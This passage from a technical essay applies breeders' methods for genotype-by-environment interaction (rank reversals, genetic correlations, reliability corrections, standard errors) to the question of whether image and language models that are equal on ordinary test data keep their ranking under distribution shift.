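To see why, pick two models at random and call their difference D₁ in one environment and D₂ in the other. These differences also have correlation r. After dividing each by its standard deviation, we can write D₁ = X and D₂ = rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X and Y are independent and normal. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D₁ and D₂ each change sign across a line through the origin, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The differences have opposite signs in two wedges of that angle, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle.

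At r = 0, half of all pairs change order, as they would in a random shuffle. The share is 33% at r = 0.5, about 20% at r = 0.8 and still 10% at r = 0.95. Falconer's ten tobacco lines, with a correlation of 0.93, provide a rough check. The formula predicts that about five of the 45 pairs will change order, and Falconer counted seven.

The standard deviations don't appear in this formula. For the ResNet-50 models it gives a reversal rate of 50% between ordinary and pixelated photographs, although imperfect correlation makes up only 9% of the interaction. Both figures can be right because almost all the reversals involve near-ties. The average gap between two models is 0.12 points on the ordinary test and 2.7 points on the pixelated one. If A leads by a tenth of a point on ordinary photographs and B leads by three points on pixelated ones, the pair counts as a full reversal, but an engineer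 who picks B loses only a tenth of a point on ordinary photographs. The split multiplies the two standard deviations together to get the imperfect-correlation part, so that part is small when either one is tiny, however many pairs change places. If the true spread on ordinary photographs is zero, there is no order to reverse and the 50% is meaningless.

The same scores can produce an even smaller figure for crossing. *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models* (Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst, 2024) divides genetic variance into "non-crossover" and "crossover" parts by comparing each genotype's performance in each environment with its average over all environments. The part that correlates perfectly and positively with the average is non-crossover variance, and the rest is crossover variance. The pixelated scores vary so much more than the ordinary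 ones that the average of the two depends almost entirely on the pixelated scores. With r = 0, this method puts the crossover share for the ResNet-50 models at 0.4%.

The 9% and 0.4% differ partly because their denominators differ. Bančič and colleagues divide by all the genetic variance, including differences in average performance, while the 9% is a share of the interaction alone. A report on a set of models should therefore state which measure it uses. The correlation and the two standard deviations are probably the most useful figures for choosing a model, since all three measures can be calculated from them.

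### Percentages, logits and other scales

A change in spread can depend on the units. Suppose model A scores 95% on the ordinary test and 68% at a new hospital, while B scores 90% and 50%. In percentage points, A's lead grows from 5 to 18. But A's odds of a correct answer are about twice B's in both places (19 to 1 against 9 to 1 on the ordinary test, and about 2 to 1 against 1 to 1 at the hospital). On the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of these odds, A's lead is almost the same in both environments, so the interaction nearly disappears.

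The effect arises because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, which compresses differences near both ends. Two models that both score above 99% must be within one point of each other, however differently they work. The logit and the probit both stretch the scale near its ends. The probit does this by converting a percentage into the matching position on a normal curve.

Changing the scale makes a large difference to one row of the table above. The ResNet-50 models average 19.7% on pixelated photographs and 9.1% on photographs with changed contrast, and the logit stretches differences almost twice as much near the lower average. Unequal spread makes up 40% of the interaction between these two tests in percentage points, but about 14% on the probit scale and 9% on the logit scale. For BiT, which scores around 50% on both tests, the logit leaves this share at 28%.

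The large difference in spread between ordinary and pixelated photographs is not a product of the scale. Unequal spread makes up 92% of that interaction in logits, against 91% in percentage points. The same goes for the 100 copies of BERT on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Their ordinary scores span only 0.09 logits, while the gap between the average model and the best one on the swapped sentences is 2.1 logits. (The worst model scored 0%, which has no finite logit.)

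Converting percentages to logits or probits can't reverse the order of two models on a test, because both rise whenever the percentage rises. Multiplying every score in one environment by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation between environments, as Waters and colleagues point out for breeding values. A curved scale such as the logit can shift the correlation somewhat, because it stretches some gaps more than others. An engineer therefore needs to justify the choice of units when reporting a change in spread, but not when reporting a crossing. Percentage points suit a hospital that wants to know how many more patients will get a wrong diagnosis. Logits are better for checking whether a gap has grown merely because the scores moved away from 100%.

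A change in spread can alter ranks when several scores are combined into one. Berry (2026), in *The ideal dairy cow for pasture-based systems*, reports that cows seldom change rank much on a single trait between grazing and indoor farms. But they can change rank on the total merit index, a weighted combination of many traits, because the spread and importance of each trait can differ between the two kinds of farm. For instance, pasture farms that need every cow to calve within a short season put much more weight on fertility.

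Combined benchmark scores can reverse in the same way. Suppose A beats B on diagnosis by 2 points at the old hospital and by 10 at the new one, while B beats A on report writing by 5 points at both. The ranking doesn't reverse on either task, but if a benchmark adds the two scores, B wins by 3 points at the old hospital and A wins by 5 at the new one. This reversal comes from a change in spread on one task, and weighting the tasks differently could remove it.

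### Conditional neutrality and antagonistic pleiotropy

The patterns so far concern whole genotypes, but geneticists have separate terms for the effects of a single gene. In conditional neutrality, one version of a gene (an allele) helps in one habitat and makes no difference in another. In antagonistic pleiotropy, different alleles are favorable in different habitats, so each one involves a trade-off.

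According to *Biotic interactions promote local adaptation to soil in plants*, the relative importance of antagonistic pleiotropy and conditional neutrality for local adaptation remains unclear, and direct experimental proof of antagonistic pleiotropy is scarce. In alpine and lowland populations of the rock cress *Arabidopsis lyrata*, most of the genetic sites with signs of selection showed them in only one population, which points to conditional neutrality. A small proportion showed a possible trade-off.

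Such counts probably understate trade-offs, because researchers have to detect an effect in two environments to establish one. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect in each habitat. It will detect both sides of a true trade-off 25% of the time and only one side 50% of the time, so two-thirds of the trade-offs it detects at all will look like conditional neutrality. Variable weather can make the problem worse by hiding an effect for a whole season. The ordinary test can mislead engineers in a similar way, because it can miss a small but real difference.

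The reaction norms of two genotypes can cross even when no single gene involves a trade-off. Suppose one plant carries an allele that helps in the cold and has no effect in the heat, while another plant carries an allele of a different gene that helps in the heat and has no effect in the cold. Each plant will do better in one environment. *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* points out that such conditionally neutral alleles can produce the pattern of a trade-off in transplant experiments, where researchers grow plants from two places in both places. The performance of two image classifiers could cross for the same reason. If one model handles pixelation well and the other handles changed contrast well, a third model might do both.

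Insect song is a well-known case of crossing between whole genotypes. Male lesser wax moths attract females with rapid ultrasonic pulses. When researchers raised related males under different conditions, some genetic lines changed rank, so the line with the more attractive song in one environment had the less attractive song in another. A female who chooses a mate by his song may therefore have sons with less attractive songs if conditions change. Researchers cannot tell from the crossing alone whether any single gene helps in one environment and harms in the other.

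A population that looks uniform can also contain genetic differences that appear only under new conditions, which geneticists call cryptic genetic variation. In the 1950s the British biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, and some grew into adults missing a wing vein. He bred from those flies for several generations and eventually obtained flies that lacked the vein even without the heat. The growing spread of the ResNet-50 models on pixelated photographs resembles the release of such hidden variation, but a larger spread does not by itself mean that the models' rank order has changed. *Fitness effects of new mutations in Chlamydomonas reinhardtii across two stress gradients* separates changes in rank from changes in spread by applying Robertson's split to lines of a single-celled alga at every pair of stress levels.

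In this comparison, an allele corresponds to a model's reliance on a particular feature of the data. Conditional neutrality may then correspond to underspecification, and antagonistic pleiotropy to structural conflict.

The genetic labels fit underspecified models well for a given pair of environments. In the toy case, the models tie until x₁ or x₂ drifts. Relying on x₁ rather than x₂ makes no difference on ordinary data, hurts when x₁ drifts, and helps when x₂ drifts. Reliance on x₁ is therefore conditionally neutral between ordinary data and either drift, and antagonistic between the two drifts. Each label describes a feature in two particular environments, so considering a third can change the label.

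An allele that helps in one habitat and is neutral in the other is better on average, so it eventually spreads through a population that lives in both. Training on a single environment doesn't favor the better feature in this way, because the choice of feature is neutral there. If engineers add examples from the second environment, the choice is no longer neutral and training can favor the better feature. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this correction need not lower the ordinary score.

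Structural conflict resembles antagonistic pleiotropy because relying on the misleading feature, such as the surgeons' ink marks around skin lesions, helps in one environment and harms in another.

Antagonistic alleles produce crossing reaction norms only if some individuals carry one version and some carry the other. Similarly, if all the models rely equally on the misleading feature, neither their spread nor their ranking changes, and the interaction variance is zero even though the trade-off is severe. To see the crossing, an engineer would have to add a different kind of model, such as one trained on photographs with the ink marks cropped out. That model should score lower than the others on the ordinary test and higher on photographs without marks.

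## Estimating the correlation between performance in two environments

The split of the interaction and the share of pairs that change order both depend on r, the correlation between true performance in the two environments. For the image classifiers, r = 0 was only a working value. For decades, breeders have estimated such correlations from noisy measurements, often without being able to test any individual in both environments.

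### Families divided between two sites

A tree grows in only one place, so breeders find out how its genotype would do elsewhere by planting its relatives there. They might collect seed from 100 mother trees, plant part of each family at one site and part at another, and compare the family averages. Burdon and Apiolaza (1998), in *More Generalised Estimation of Between-trait Genetic Correlations Using Data from Collateral Relatives*, call the correlation between the two sites a type B correlation, because the two sets of measurements come from different members of the same families. In a type A correlation, such as that between height and wood density, both measurements come from the same individuals.

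Suppose the family averages have a variance of 5 at the first site and 12 at the second, and the covariance between the two sets of averages is 4.2. Some of that variance comes from the luck of the individual trees. If trees of the same family have a variance of 20 at the first site, and each family has 20 trees there, luck adds 20/20 = 1 to the variance of the averages. The families themselves account for the other 4. At the second site the variance within families is 60, so luck adds 3 and the families account for 9. The covariance needs no such adjustment, because different trees grow at the two sites and their luck is unrelated. The correlation is therefore

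r = 4.2 / √(4 × 9) = 0.70

The plain correlation between the averages would be 4.2 / √(5 × 12) = 0.54, which is too low because luck inflates both variances. *A comparison of methods to estimate cross-environment genetic correlations* concludes that the plain correlation is good enough for testing whether any correlation exists, but that researchers should separate the variances first to estimate its size.

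Yamada (1962), in *Genotype by Environment Interaction and Genetic Correlation of the same Trait*, showed how to calculate the correlation from the genetic variance G and interaction variance V in an analysis of variance. If the genotypes vary equally in both environments, r = G / (G + V). This formula would give an engineer a badly misleading estimate if the models varied much more on one test than on the other. For the ResNet-50 classifiers, with standard deviations of 0.11 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, it would give 0.09 even if the true correlation were 1.

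Tree breeders have a particular reason to prefer a correlation to an analysis of variance. Burdon (1977), in *Genetic Correlation as a Concept for Studying Genotype-Environment Interaction*, points out that growers of annual crops often compare a few established varieties across seasons that never repeat. In forestry, the sites are permanent and breeders keep creating new genotypes. Breeders therefore benefit from knowing which few sites can represent the rest, and the correlation between each pair of sites helps identify them. AI developers are in a similar position, since they often replace their models and can use the same stress test on each new one.

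### The 0.8 threshold

Breeders often treat a genetic correlation below 0.8 as a sign that the interaction matters in practice. They credit the rule to Robertson, who also devised the split of the interaction into two parts, but their descriptions of it vary. *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions*, a study of pigs, calls 0.8 the threshold of "biological importance". *Genome-wide association studies dissect the G × E interaction for agronomic traits*, a study of safflowers, takes a value of 0.8 or less to mean considerable re-ranking. *Definition of Environmental Variables and Critical Periods to Evaluate Heat Tolerance* gives both 0.7 and 0.8 as common thresholds.

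The share of pairs that change order rises steadily as the correlation falls, with no jump at 0.8. If performance is normally distributed, the share is 14% at a correlation of 0.9, 20% at 0.8 and 25% at 0.7. A more useful threshold depends on the decision. *Genomic selection improves the possibility of applying multiple breeding programs* (2019) uses a break-even correlation, at which one joint breeding program for two environments makes as much genetic progress as two separate programs. Above that correlation, the joint program makes more progress. A company deciding whether to build one diagnostic model for all hospitals or one for each type of hospital could look for its own break-even correlation.

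Estimates are also rarely precise enough to justify a sharp cutoff. In the pig study, the correlations between herds in Beijing and Fujian ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for four traits, with standard errors of 0.13 to 0.16. All four are below 0.8, but none by more than about 1.3 standard errors, so any of the true values could be above 0.8.

### French dairy cattle and rainbow trout

Huquet, Leclerc and Ducrocq (2012), in *Modelling and estimation of genotype by environment interactions for production traits*, studied French dairy cows. They sorted herds into three groups by management and treated milk yield in each group as a separate trait, as Falconer had proposed. Their software had trouble finding a solution because the correlations between groups were so close to 1, with the lowest at 0.98.

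Huquet and colleagues then modelled each cow's genetic merit as a straight-line function of herd environment. For Holstein and Normande cows, the correlation between genetic merit in different environments averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for every trait. They conclude that there was no real re-ranking, which fairly describes most French farms. Between the most extreme Holstein environments, though, the correlations for milk, fat and protein yield fell to between 0.60 and 0.68. These low values are less certain because they depend on reaction norms being straight lines all the way to the extremes.

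The size of the cows' genetic differences differed between types of herd, but their genetic ranking barely changed. The genetic standard deviation of Holstein milk yield was about 914 kilograms in the herds with the most emphasis on milk and 769 kilograms in the least intensive ones.

The results for rainbow trout were very different. In *Identifying environmental variables explaining genotype-by-environment interaction for body weight of rainbow trout* (2014), Sae-Lim, Komen and colleagues took 100 families of full siblings from a breeding company in Washington State. They kept some of each family there, sent the rest as eggs to West Virginia, Germany and Lake Titicaca in Peru, and later analyzed the harvest weights of 8,976 fish. They treated weight at each farm as a separate trait and estimated the correlations between farms. The lowest correlation was 0.25, between Washington and Peru,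 so a family's growth in Washington is a poor guide to its growth in Peru. The highest was 0.61, between Washington and West Virginia. The standard errors were 0.10 to 0.13.

Sae-Lim and colleagues also estimated the correlations from straight reaction norms. Their estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, depending on which environmental variable they used to place the farms along a line. For Washington and Peru alone, the range was 0.56 to 0.99. The standard errors of the 0.99 estimates rounded to zero, although the separate-trait estimate for the same two farms was 0.25. A standard error measures the uncertainty due to chance differences among the fish, assuming the model is right.

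The range of environments probably explains much of the contrast between the species. The cows all lived in one country, while the trout lived on three continents, and Huquet and colleagues note that other studies of dairy cattle have found lower correlations between countries. For another trait, the fertility of young Nellore cows, Mota, Arikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-trait GWAS of reaction norm parameters reveals environment-responsive loci influencing reproductive performance*, found correlations from 0.15 to 0.98, depending on how much two South American environments differed in quality. A single correlation for the robustness of "language models" or "image classifiers" would be no more meaningful than one for cattle.

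### Separating true differences from test noise

Unlike tree breeders, engineers can give the same trained model every test, so they can estimate a type A correlation directly, without data from relatives. They still have to remove the effect of test noise.

Luck can also affect the covariance. The damaged photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' image tests are copies of the ordinary test photographs, so a model that happens to suit those pictures may score higher on both tests. This would raise the correlation even if the model's true performance were no better than average. Burdon and Apiolaza address the same problem in trials where some plants supply both measurements by adjusting the covariance according to how many do. An engineer can avoid it by scoring the models on the undamaged versions of half the photographs and the damaged versions of the other half. This makes the design more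 like type B, in which each tree is measured in only one environment.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to measure the noise in a single test. Imagine that all the models are equally good and that each one's errors fall independently, so that a mistake on one example makes a mistake on another no more likely. The models' scores will still differ, because some will happen to make fewer mistakes. If a share pᵢ of the models gets example i wrong, the variance of the scores on a test with n examples will be

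N = (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If some models are truly better, they will tend to be right on many examples at once, and the measured variance M will be larger than N. Jordan proves that the excess, with a small adjustment, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true performance:

T = (M − N) × n/(n − 1)

Jordan trained 60,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs with a test set of 10,000. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors alone would produce 0.145. The true variance is therefore about 0.149² − 0.145² = 0.0012, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.034 points. (Jordan's figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.033.)

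A simpler experiment supports this result. Jordan divided the test photographs into two halves. The network that scored highest on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, so choosing the best seed on the ordinary test would not have helped.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a task with 1,725 test examples. Dividing the true variance by the measured variance gives the reliability of each test:

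| Models | Measured standard deviation | True standard deviation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks, short training | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 networks, full training | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

The noise is about 0.8 points for both BERT models, but the true variance is roughly 100 times as large for BERT-large because its fine-tuning is unstable and some runs go badly wrong. Reliability also depends on the length of training. The CIFAR-10 networks show true differences in quality after a short training run, but these almost vanish by the end of a full one.

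More test examples raise reliability, just as more plots raise heritability. Doubling the number of examples halves the noise variance. Raising BERT-base's reliability from 0.07 to 0.5 would require about 13.5 times as many examples, or roughly 23,000.

### Correcting an observed correlation

If the two tests use separate examples, noise increases both variances but leaves the covariance alone, just as in the trial with two sites. The observed correlation is therefore too close to zero, and the correction is

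true r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

In the tree example, the reliabilities of the family averages are 4/5 = 0.8 and 9/12 = 0.75. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.54 by √(0.8 × 0.75) gives 0.70 again. The correction works well when both reliabilities are high. For example, if two tests each have a reliability of 0.86, as the BERT-large test does, an observed correlation of 0.43 becomes 0.50.

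When reliability is low, the correction greatly increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate. For the 50 ResNet-50 models, D'Amour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on ObjectNet, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. They don't give the reliability of the ordinary test for these models, but 0.07 is a reasonable guess, since it is close to Jordan's result for ResNet-18. Even if the ObjectNet scores contained no noise, the correction would divide the estimate and both ends of the interval by √0.07, or 0.26, giving an estimate of 0.83 and an interval from −0.23 to 1.78.

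A correlation can't exceed 1, so these data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a perfect positive one. An estimate of 0.83 would pass the breeders' threshold of 0.8, but it would be a mistake to report it as evidence that the ranking carries over. (The 0.22 is a correlation between ranks, for which the formula is only approximate, but that hardly matters with an interval this wide.)

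The 30 BiT models had an observed correlation of 0.47 between the same two tests. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so unless chance inflated the observed value, the product of the two tests' reliabilities must be at least 0.47², or 0.22. But the permutation test found that the BiT models' scores on ordinary photographs varied no more than chance would predict. The reliability of those scores therefore seems much lower, and at least some of the observed correlation is probably due to chance.

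### Pretraining runs as families

Engineers can test the same model in two environments, so they don't need relatives, but trained models can still form families. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The 20 fine-tuned models from each pretraining run are like siblings, and the question is how much of the variation in performance lies between the five families.

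D'Amour and colleagues report an F statistic for each test, which compares the variance between families with the variance within them. In the usual analysis of variance, F is about 1 if the families don't differ. Each unit of between-family variance counts 20 times, because each family average rests on 20 models, so the ratio of between-family to within-family variance is (F − 1)/20. The share of all the variance that lies between families is then

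(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20)

The table applies this formula to three of the tests. The intervals assume normally distributed scores and equal variance within each family.

| Test | F | Share between families | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, same genres as in training | 1.71 | 0.03 | 0 to 0.40 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.67 |
| Added negation, same genres | 19.62 | 0.48 | 0.22 to 0.89 |

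Which pretraining run a model came from hardly affects its score on the ordinary test, but it accounts for about half the variance in scores on the test that adds an irrelevant negation to the sentences. An engineer who wanted a model that performs well on such sentences could improve the odds by pretraining again, while fine-tuning the same pretrained copy many times would sample only the other half of the variation.

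Five families are too few to measure these shares well. The interval for HANS includes both a negligible effect of pretraining and a dominant one, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the F test probably don't hold.

A large share also doesn't prove that the families would differ on new sentences. On a second standard test, with genres of text that were absent from training, all 100 models scored between 83.8% and 84.7%, but F was 20.18 and the between-family share was 0.49. Models in the same family may make the same mistakes, so if a pretrained copy happens to suit the sentences in the test, all 20 of its descendants can benefit, and this chance advantage will look like a family difference. To rule this out, an engineer would have to check that the same families lead on a new set of sentences.

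Families also reduce the amount of information in a set of models. D'Amour and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between accuracy with added negation and accuracy with spelling errors, over all 100 models. About half the variance on each test lies between families (0.48 and 0.55), so siblings tend to have similar scores on both. As a rough guide, the effective number of models is

100 / (1 + 19 × 0.48 × 0.55) ≈ 17

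The standard error of the correlation is then about 0.21, compared with 0.08 for 100 unrelated models.

### When the models are truly equal

The correlation is undefined if the models perform exactly equally well on ordinary data, as in the toy case with two features. If their performance is nearly equal, as with the ResNet-50 models, the correlation exists but is almost impossible to estimate.

This limitation affects every underspecified pipeline. It would be much smaller for Jordan's BERT-large models, whose reliability is 0.86, but those models are not equal even on the ordinary test, where their accuracy can differ by more than 15 points. Adding weaker or older models would increase the variance and make a correlation easier to estimate, but the correlation would then describe the wider set of models.

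For an underspecified pipeline, engineers should therefore report the variance in true performance out of distribution. Jordan's results for 1,000 ResNet-18 models show what such a report could look like. Of the four test sets, ImageNet-V2 is a newer one meant to resemble the original ImageNet test set, while the other three contain quite different pictures.

| Test | True standard deviation (points) |
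|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The models differ five to eight times as much on the last three tests as on the ordinary one. If the scores are normally distributed, the average gap between two models is 1.13 standard deviations, or 0.29 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Jordan calculates that 50 training runs will on average include two models that differ by more than a point on that test. This difference is real but modest, and much smaller than the one between the ResNet-50 models on pixelated photographs.

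Jordan also compared the models' scores on each pair of tests. Scores on the ordinary test explained less than 1% of the variance in scores on any of the three shifted tests, so the observed correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. These weak correlations don't show that ordinary accuracy is unrelated to accuracy on shifted data, because the ordinary test has a reliability of only 0.08. With that reliability, an observed correlation of 0.1 would correspond to a true one of at least 0.35.

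Correlations between two shifted tests are more trustworthy, because the models truly differ on both. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch had an observed correlation of about 0.37. Jordan suggests this may be because both contain many sketch-like images. ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet had almost no correlation, so a model that does well on sketches is not especially likely to do well on familiar objects in odd positions. The breeders' correlation is useful for comparing two shifted tests, even when it fails between ordinary and shifted data.

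### How many models an estimate needs

Bijma and Bastiaansen (2014), in *Standard error of the genetic correlation*, give a formula for the precision of a type B correlation. With K families, a true correlation r, and reliabilities a and b in the two environments, the standard error is approximately

√{ [1/(ab) + (1 + 0.5/a² + 0.5/b² − 2/a − 2/b)·r² + r⁴] / (K − 1) }

If both reliabilities are 1, the formula reduces to the familiar (1 − r²)/√(K − 1). In simulations of 320 breeding schemes, it was off by 3.2% on average. Bijma and Bastiaansen expect it to apply beyond the family designs they tested. The same algebra holds for independently trained models, with K as the number of models, if the two tests use separate examples.

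The table shows how many models are needed for a standard error of 0.1, which means a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 on either side of the estimate.

| Reliabilities of the two tests | True r = 0 | True r = 0.5 | True r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 101 | 57 | 14 |
| 0.86 and 0.86 | 136 | 85 | 30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 401 | 332 | 250 |
| 0.07 and 0.86 | about 1,660 | about 3,490 | about 6,360 |

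The last row is only a rough guide. Bijma and Bastiaansen found that their formula was less accurate when some estimates of genetic variance were near zero, which will happen often with a reliability of 0.07. But the row still shows that training a few more models won't make the comparison between ordinary and shifted data useful.

Even a standard error of 0.1 may be too large. Bijma and Bastiaansen recommend about 0.05 for breeders who need to tell a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.9, which they find usually takes more than 100 families. Using few families and clones can also bias the estimate. In simulated trials of radiata pine, *Genotype by environment interaction for growth and Dothistroma resistance* reports an estimate of about 0.58 with a standard error below 0.1 when two environments shared 35 to 50 families and ten clones from each. With 5 to 15 families and two clones from each,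 the estimate fell to around 0.5 and the standard error rose to 0.2–0.27.

A simpler formula in the standard genetics textbook makes the standard error proportional to 1 − r², so it gives zero when the correlation is 1. That is badly wrong unless the reliabilities are also close to 1. With 100 families and reliabilities of 0.5, Bijma and Bastiaansen's formula gives a standard error of 0.14 at the same correlation. Burdon and Apiolaza warn that any standard error can be a crude guide near −1 and 1, because the estimates are often far from normally distributed. They favor the bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly draws new samples from the data, recomputes the correlation, and looks at the range of results. For models that share pretraining runs, an engineer should draw whole families, because drawing single models would treat models from the same run as unrelated.

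Adding test examples often costs less than training more models. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, one test has a reliability of 0.86, and the other has BERT-base's 0.07. Estimating the correlation with a standard error of 0.1 would then take about 3,490 models. Expanding the less reliable test from 1,725 examples to about 23,000 would raise its reliability to 0.5 and reduce the number of models needed to about 174.

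## Choosing which models and which test environments to compare

Among image classifiers that differ only in their random seed, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicts accuracy on unusual ones. Yet one of the best-known findings in robustness research is that models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data, and by a predictable amount. Both results are sound, but they come from very different sets of models.

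### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy, both in probits, and fitted a straight line. The R² of the fit is the share of the variance the line accounts for, so an R² of 0.996 means a correlation of 0.998.

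The fits were close, with an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer collection of similar pictures. R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on later years and scored on their worst region. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line rather than off it. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". If it held everywhere, an engineer could pick the model with the best ordinary score and skip the stress tests.

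Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which models look for tumors. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation remained after the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed can't be the only cause. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed one line (R² of 0.88), and models trained from scratch followed another much more loosely (R² of 0.54).

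### How a narrow set of models weakens the correlation

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how widely the compared models vary in ordinary accuracy. Models on Miller and colleagues' plots lie close to a line, with a little scatter around it. The scatter hardly matters when ordinary accuracy runs from poor to excellent, but it accounts for most of the remaining differences between models when they all have nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

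The effect is easy to calculate. Let X be a model's in-distribution accuracy and Y its out-of-distribution accuracy, each in units of its standard deviation across the varied set. If their correlation in that set is r, then Y equals rX plus scatter with a variance of 1 − r². Now take a narrower set, in which the standard deviation of X is only u times as large. The part of Y that follows X has a variance of r²u², and the scatter still has a variance of 1 − r². The correlation in the narrow set is the square root of the share that follows X:

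r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.95 and u = 0.05, this is 0.0475 / 0.316, or 0.15. A study of 50 seeds would probably miss a correlation that weak, even though the relation across varied models is almost perfect.

| Correlation in the varied set | u = 0.2 | u = 0.05 | u = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The last column is probably the most realistic for seeds. The scores of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs. A set with equal numbers of ResNet-50 and BiT models, whose average scores are 10.3 points apart, would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which makes u about 0.02. Test noise would then bring the measured correlation even closer to zero.

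The formula assumes that the same straight line holds within the narrow set, and that models in the narrow set scatter around it as widely as the varied ones do. Models that differ only in their seed share a design and a training set, so they might well scatter less. Jordan's seed experiments allow a rough check that avoids the second assumption, because a correlation equals the slope of the line times the standard deviation on ordinary photographs divided by the standard deviation on sketches. Jordan's ResNet-18 models had true standard deviations of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. If each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought one extra point on sketches, the true correlation would be 0.034/0.257, or 0.13. If it brought two, the correlation would be 0.26. In both cases, over 90% of the variance on sketches is unrelated to ordinary accuracy.

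So a narrow range explains why the correlation vanishes, but not why equally accurate models scatter much more on pixelated photographs than on brightened ones. It also can't explain Camelyon17, where even a varied set of models scattered widely. And under the formula, a narrow range can't turn a positive correlation negative, so if better models do worse on shifted data, there must be another reason.

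### When the better model does worse elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher accuracy in familiar environments had lower accuracy in new ones, starting with Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's builders had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. Most of this pattern came from the length of retraining, and the retraining seed made little difference.

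When they then plotted only the models with ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the inverse pattern disappeared. All the models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, and large differences between the original networks hid the smaller trade-off within each one. Teney and colleagues think this is why a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, which compared many designs and datasets, found no trade-off. A breeder would recognize the problem, because a correlation between families can differ from the correlation within them, even in sign.

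These comparisons covered a narrow range of ordinary accuracy. To widen it, Teney and colleagues trained thousands more last layers with an extra penalty that pushed models to rely on different features. The inverse pattern then became obvious, although the two accuracies rose together in a second group of models. Few engineers would train models this way, so the result shows that better models for the new hospital exist, but not that an ordinary pipeline would find them. Standard training methods also produced inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On two of them, a set of birds in front of misleading backgrounds and a set of research papers from different years, choosing the model with the best in-distribution score meant missing the best out-of-distribution score.

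Teney and colleagues attribute these cases to misspecification, their term for structural conflict. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that wrong labels in the training data can make the conflict worse. To fit a wrong label, a network must give weight to a detail of that example that is irrelevant to the task. Relying on such details may do little harm on ordinary data, but a shift can change many of them at once.

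Sanyal and colleagues tested this with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images. They selected the images so that an image's region partly predicted its label, and added noise to the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though weaker, when the researchers kept the networks from memorizing the noise by stopping training early or using smaller networks. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

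This demonstrates a mechanism well, but the noise was heavy and the researchers planted the misleading feature themselves. It doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have both heavy noise and a misleading feature.

### Which changes do benchmarks leave out?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that accuracy on the line is mainly a sign that a benchmark contains the wrong kind of shift. If a shortcut still works in the new environment, a model that uses it loses no accuracy, and the model that exploits every correlation in its training data will be the most accurate in both environments. This would also explain why standard training often beats methods designed for robustness.

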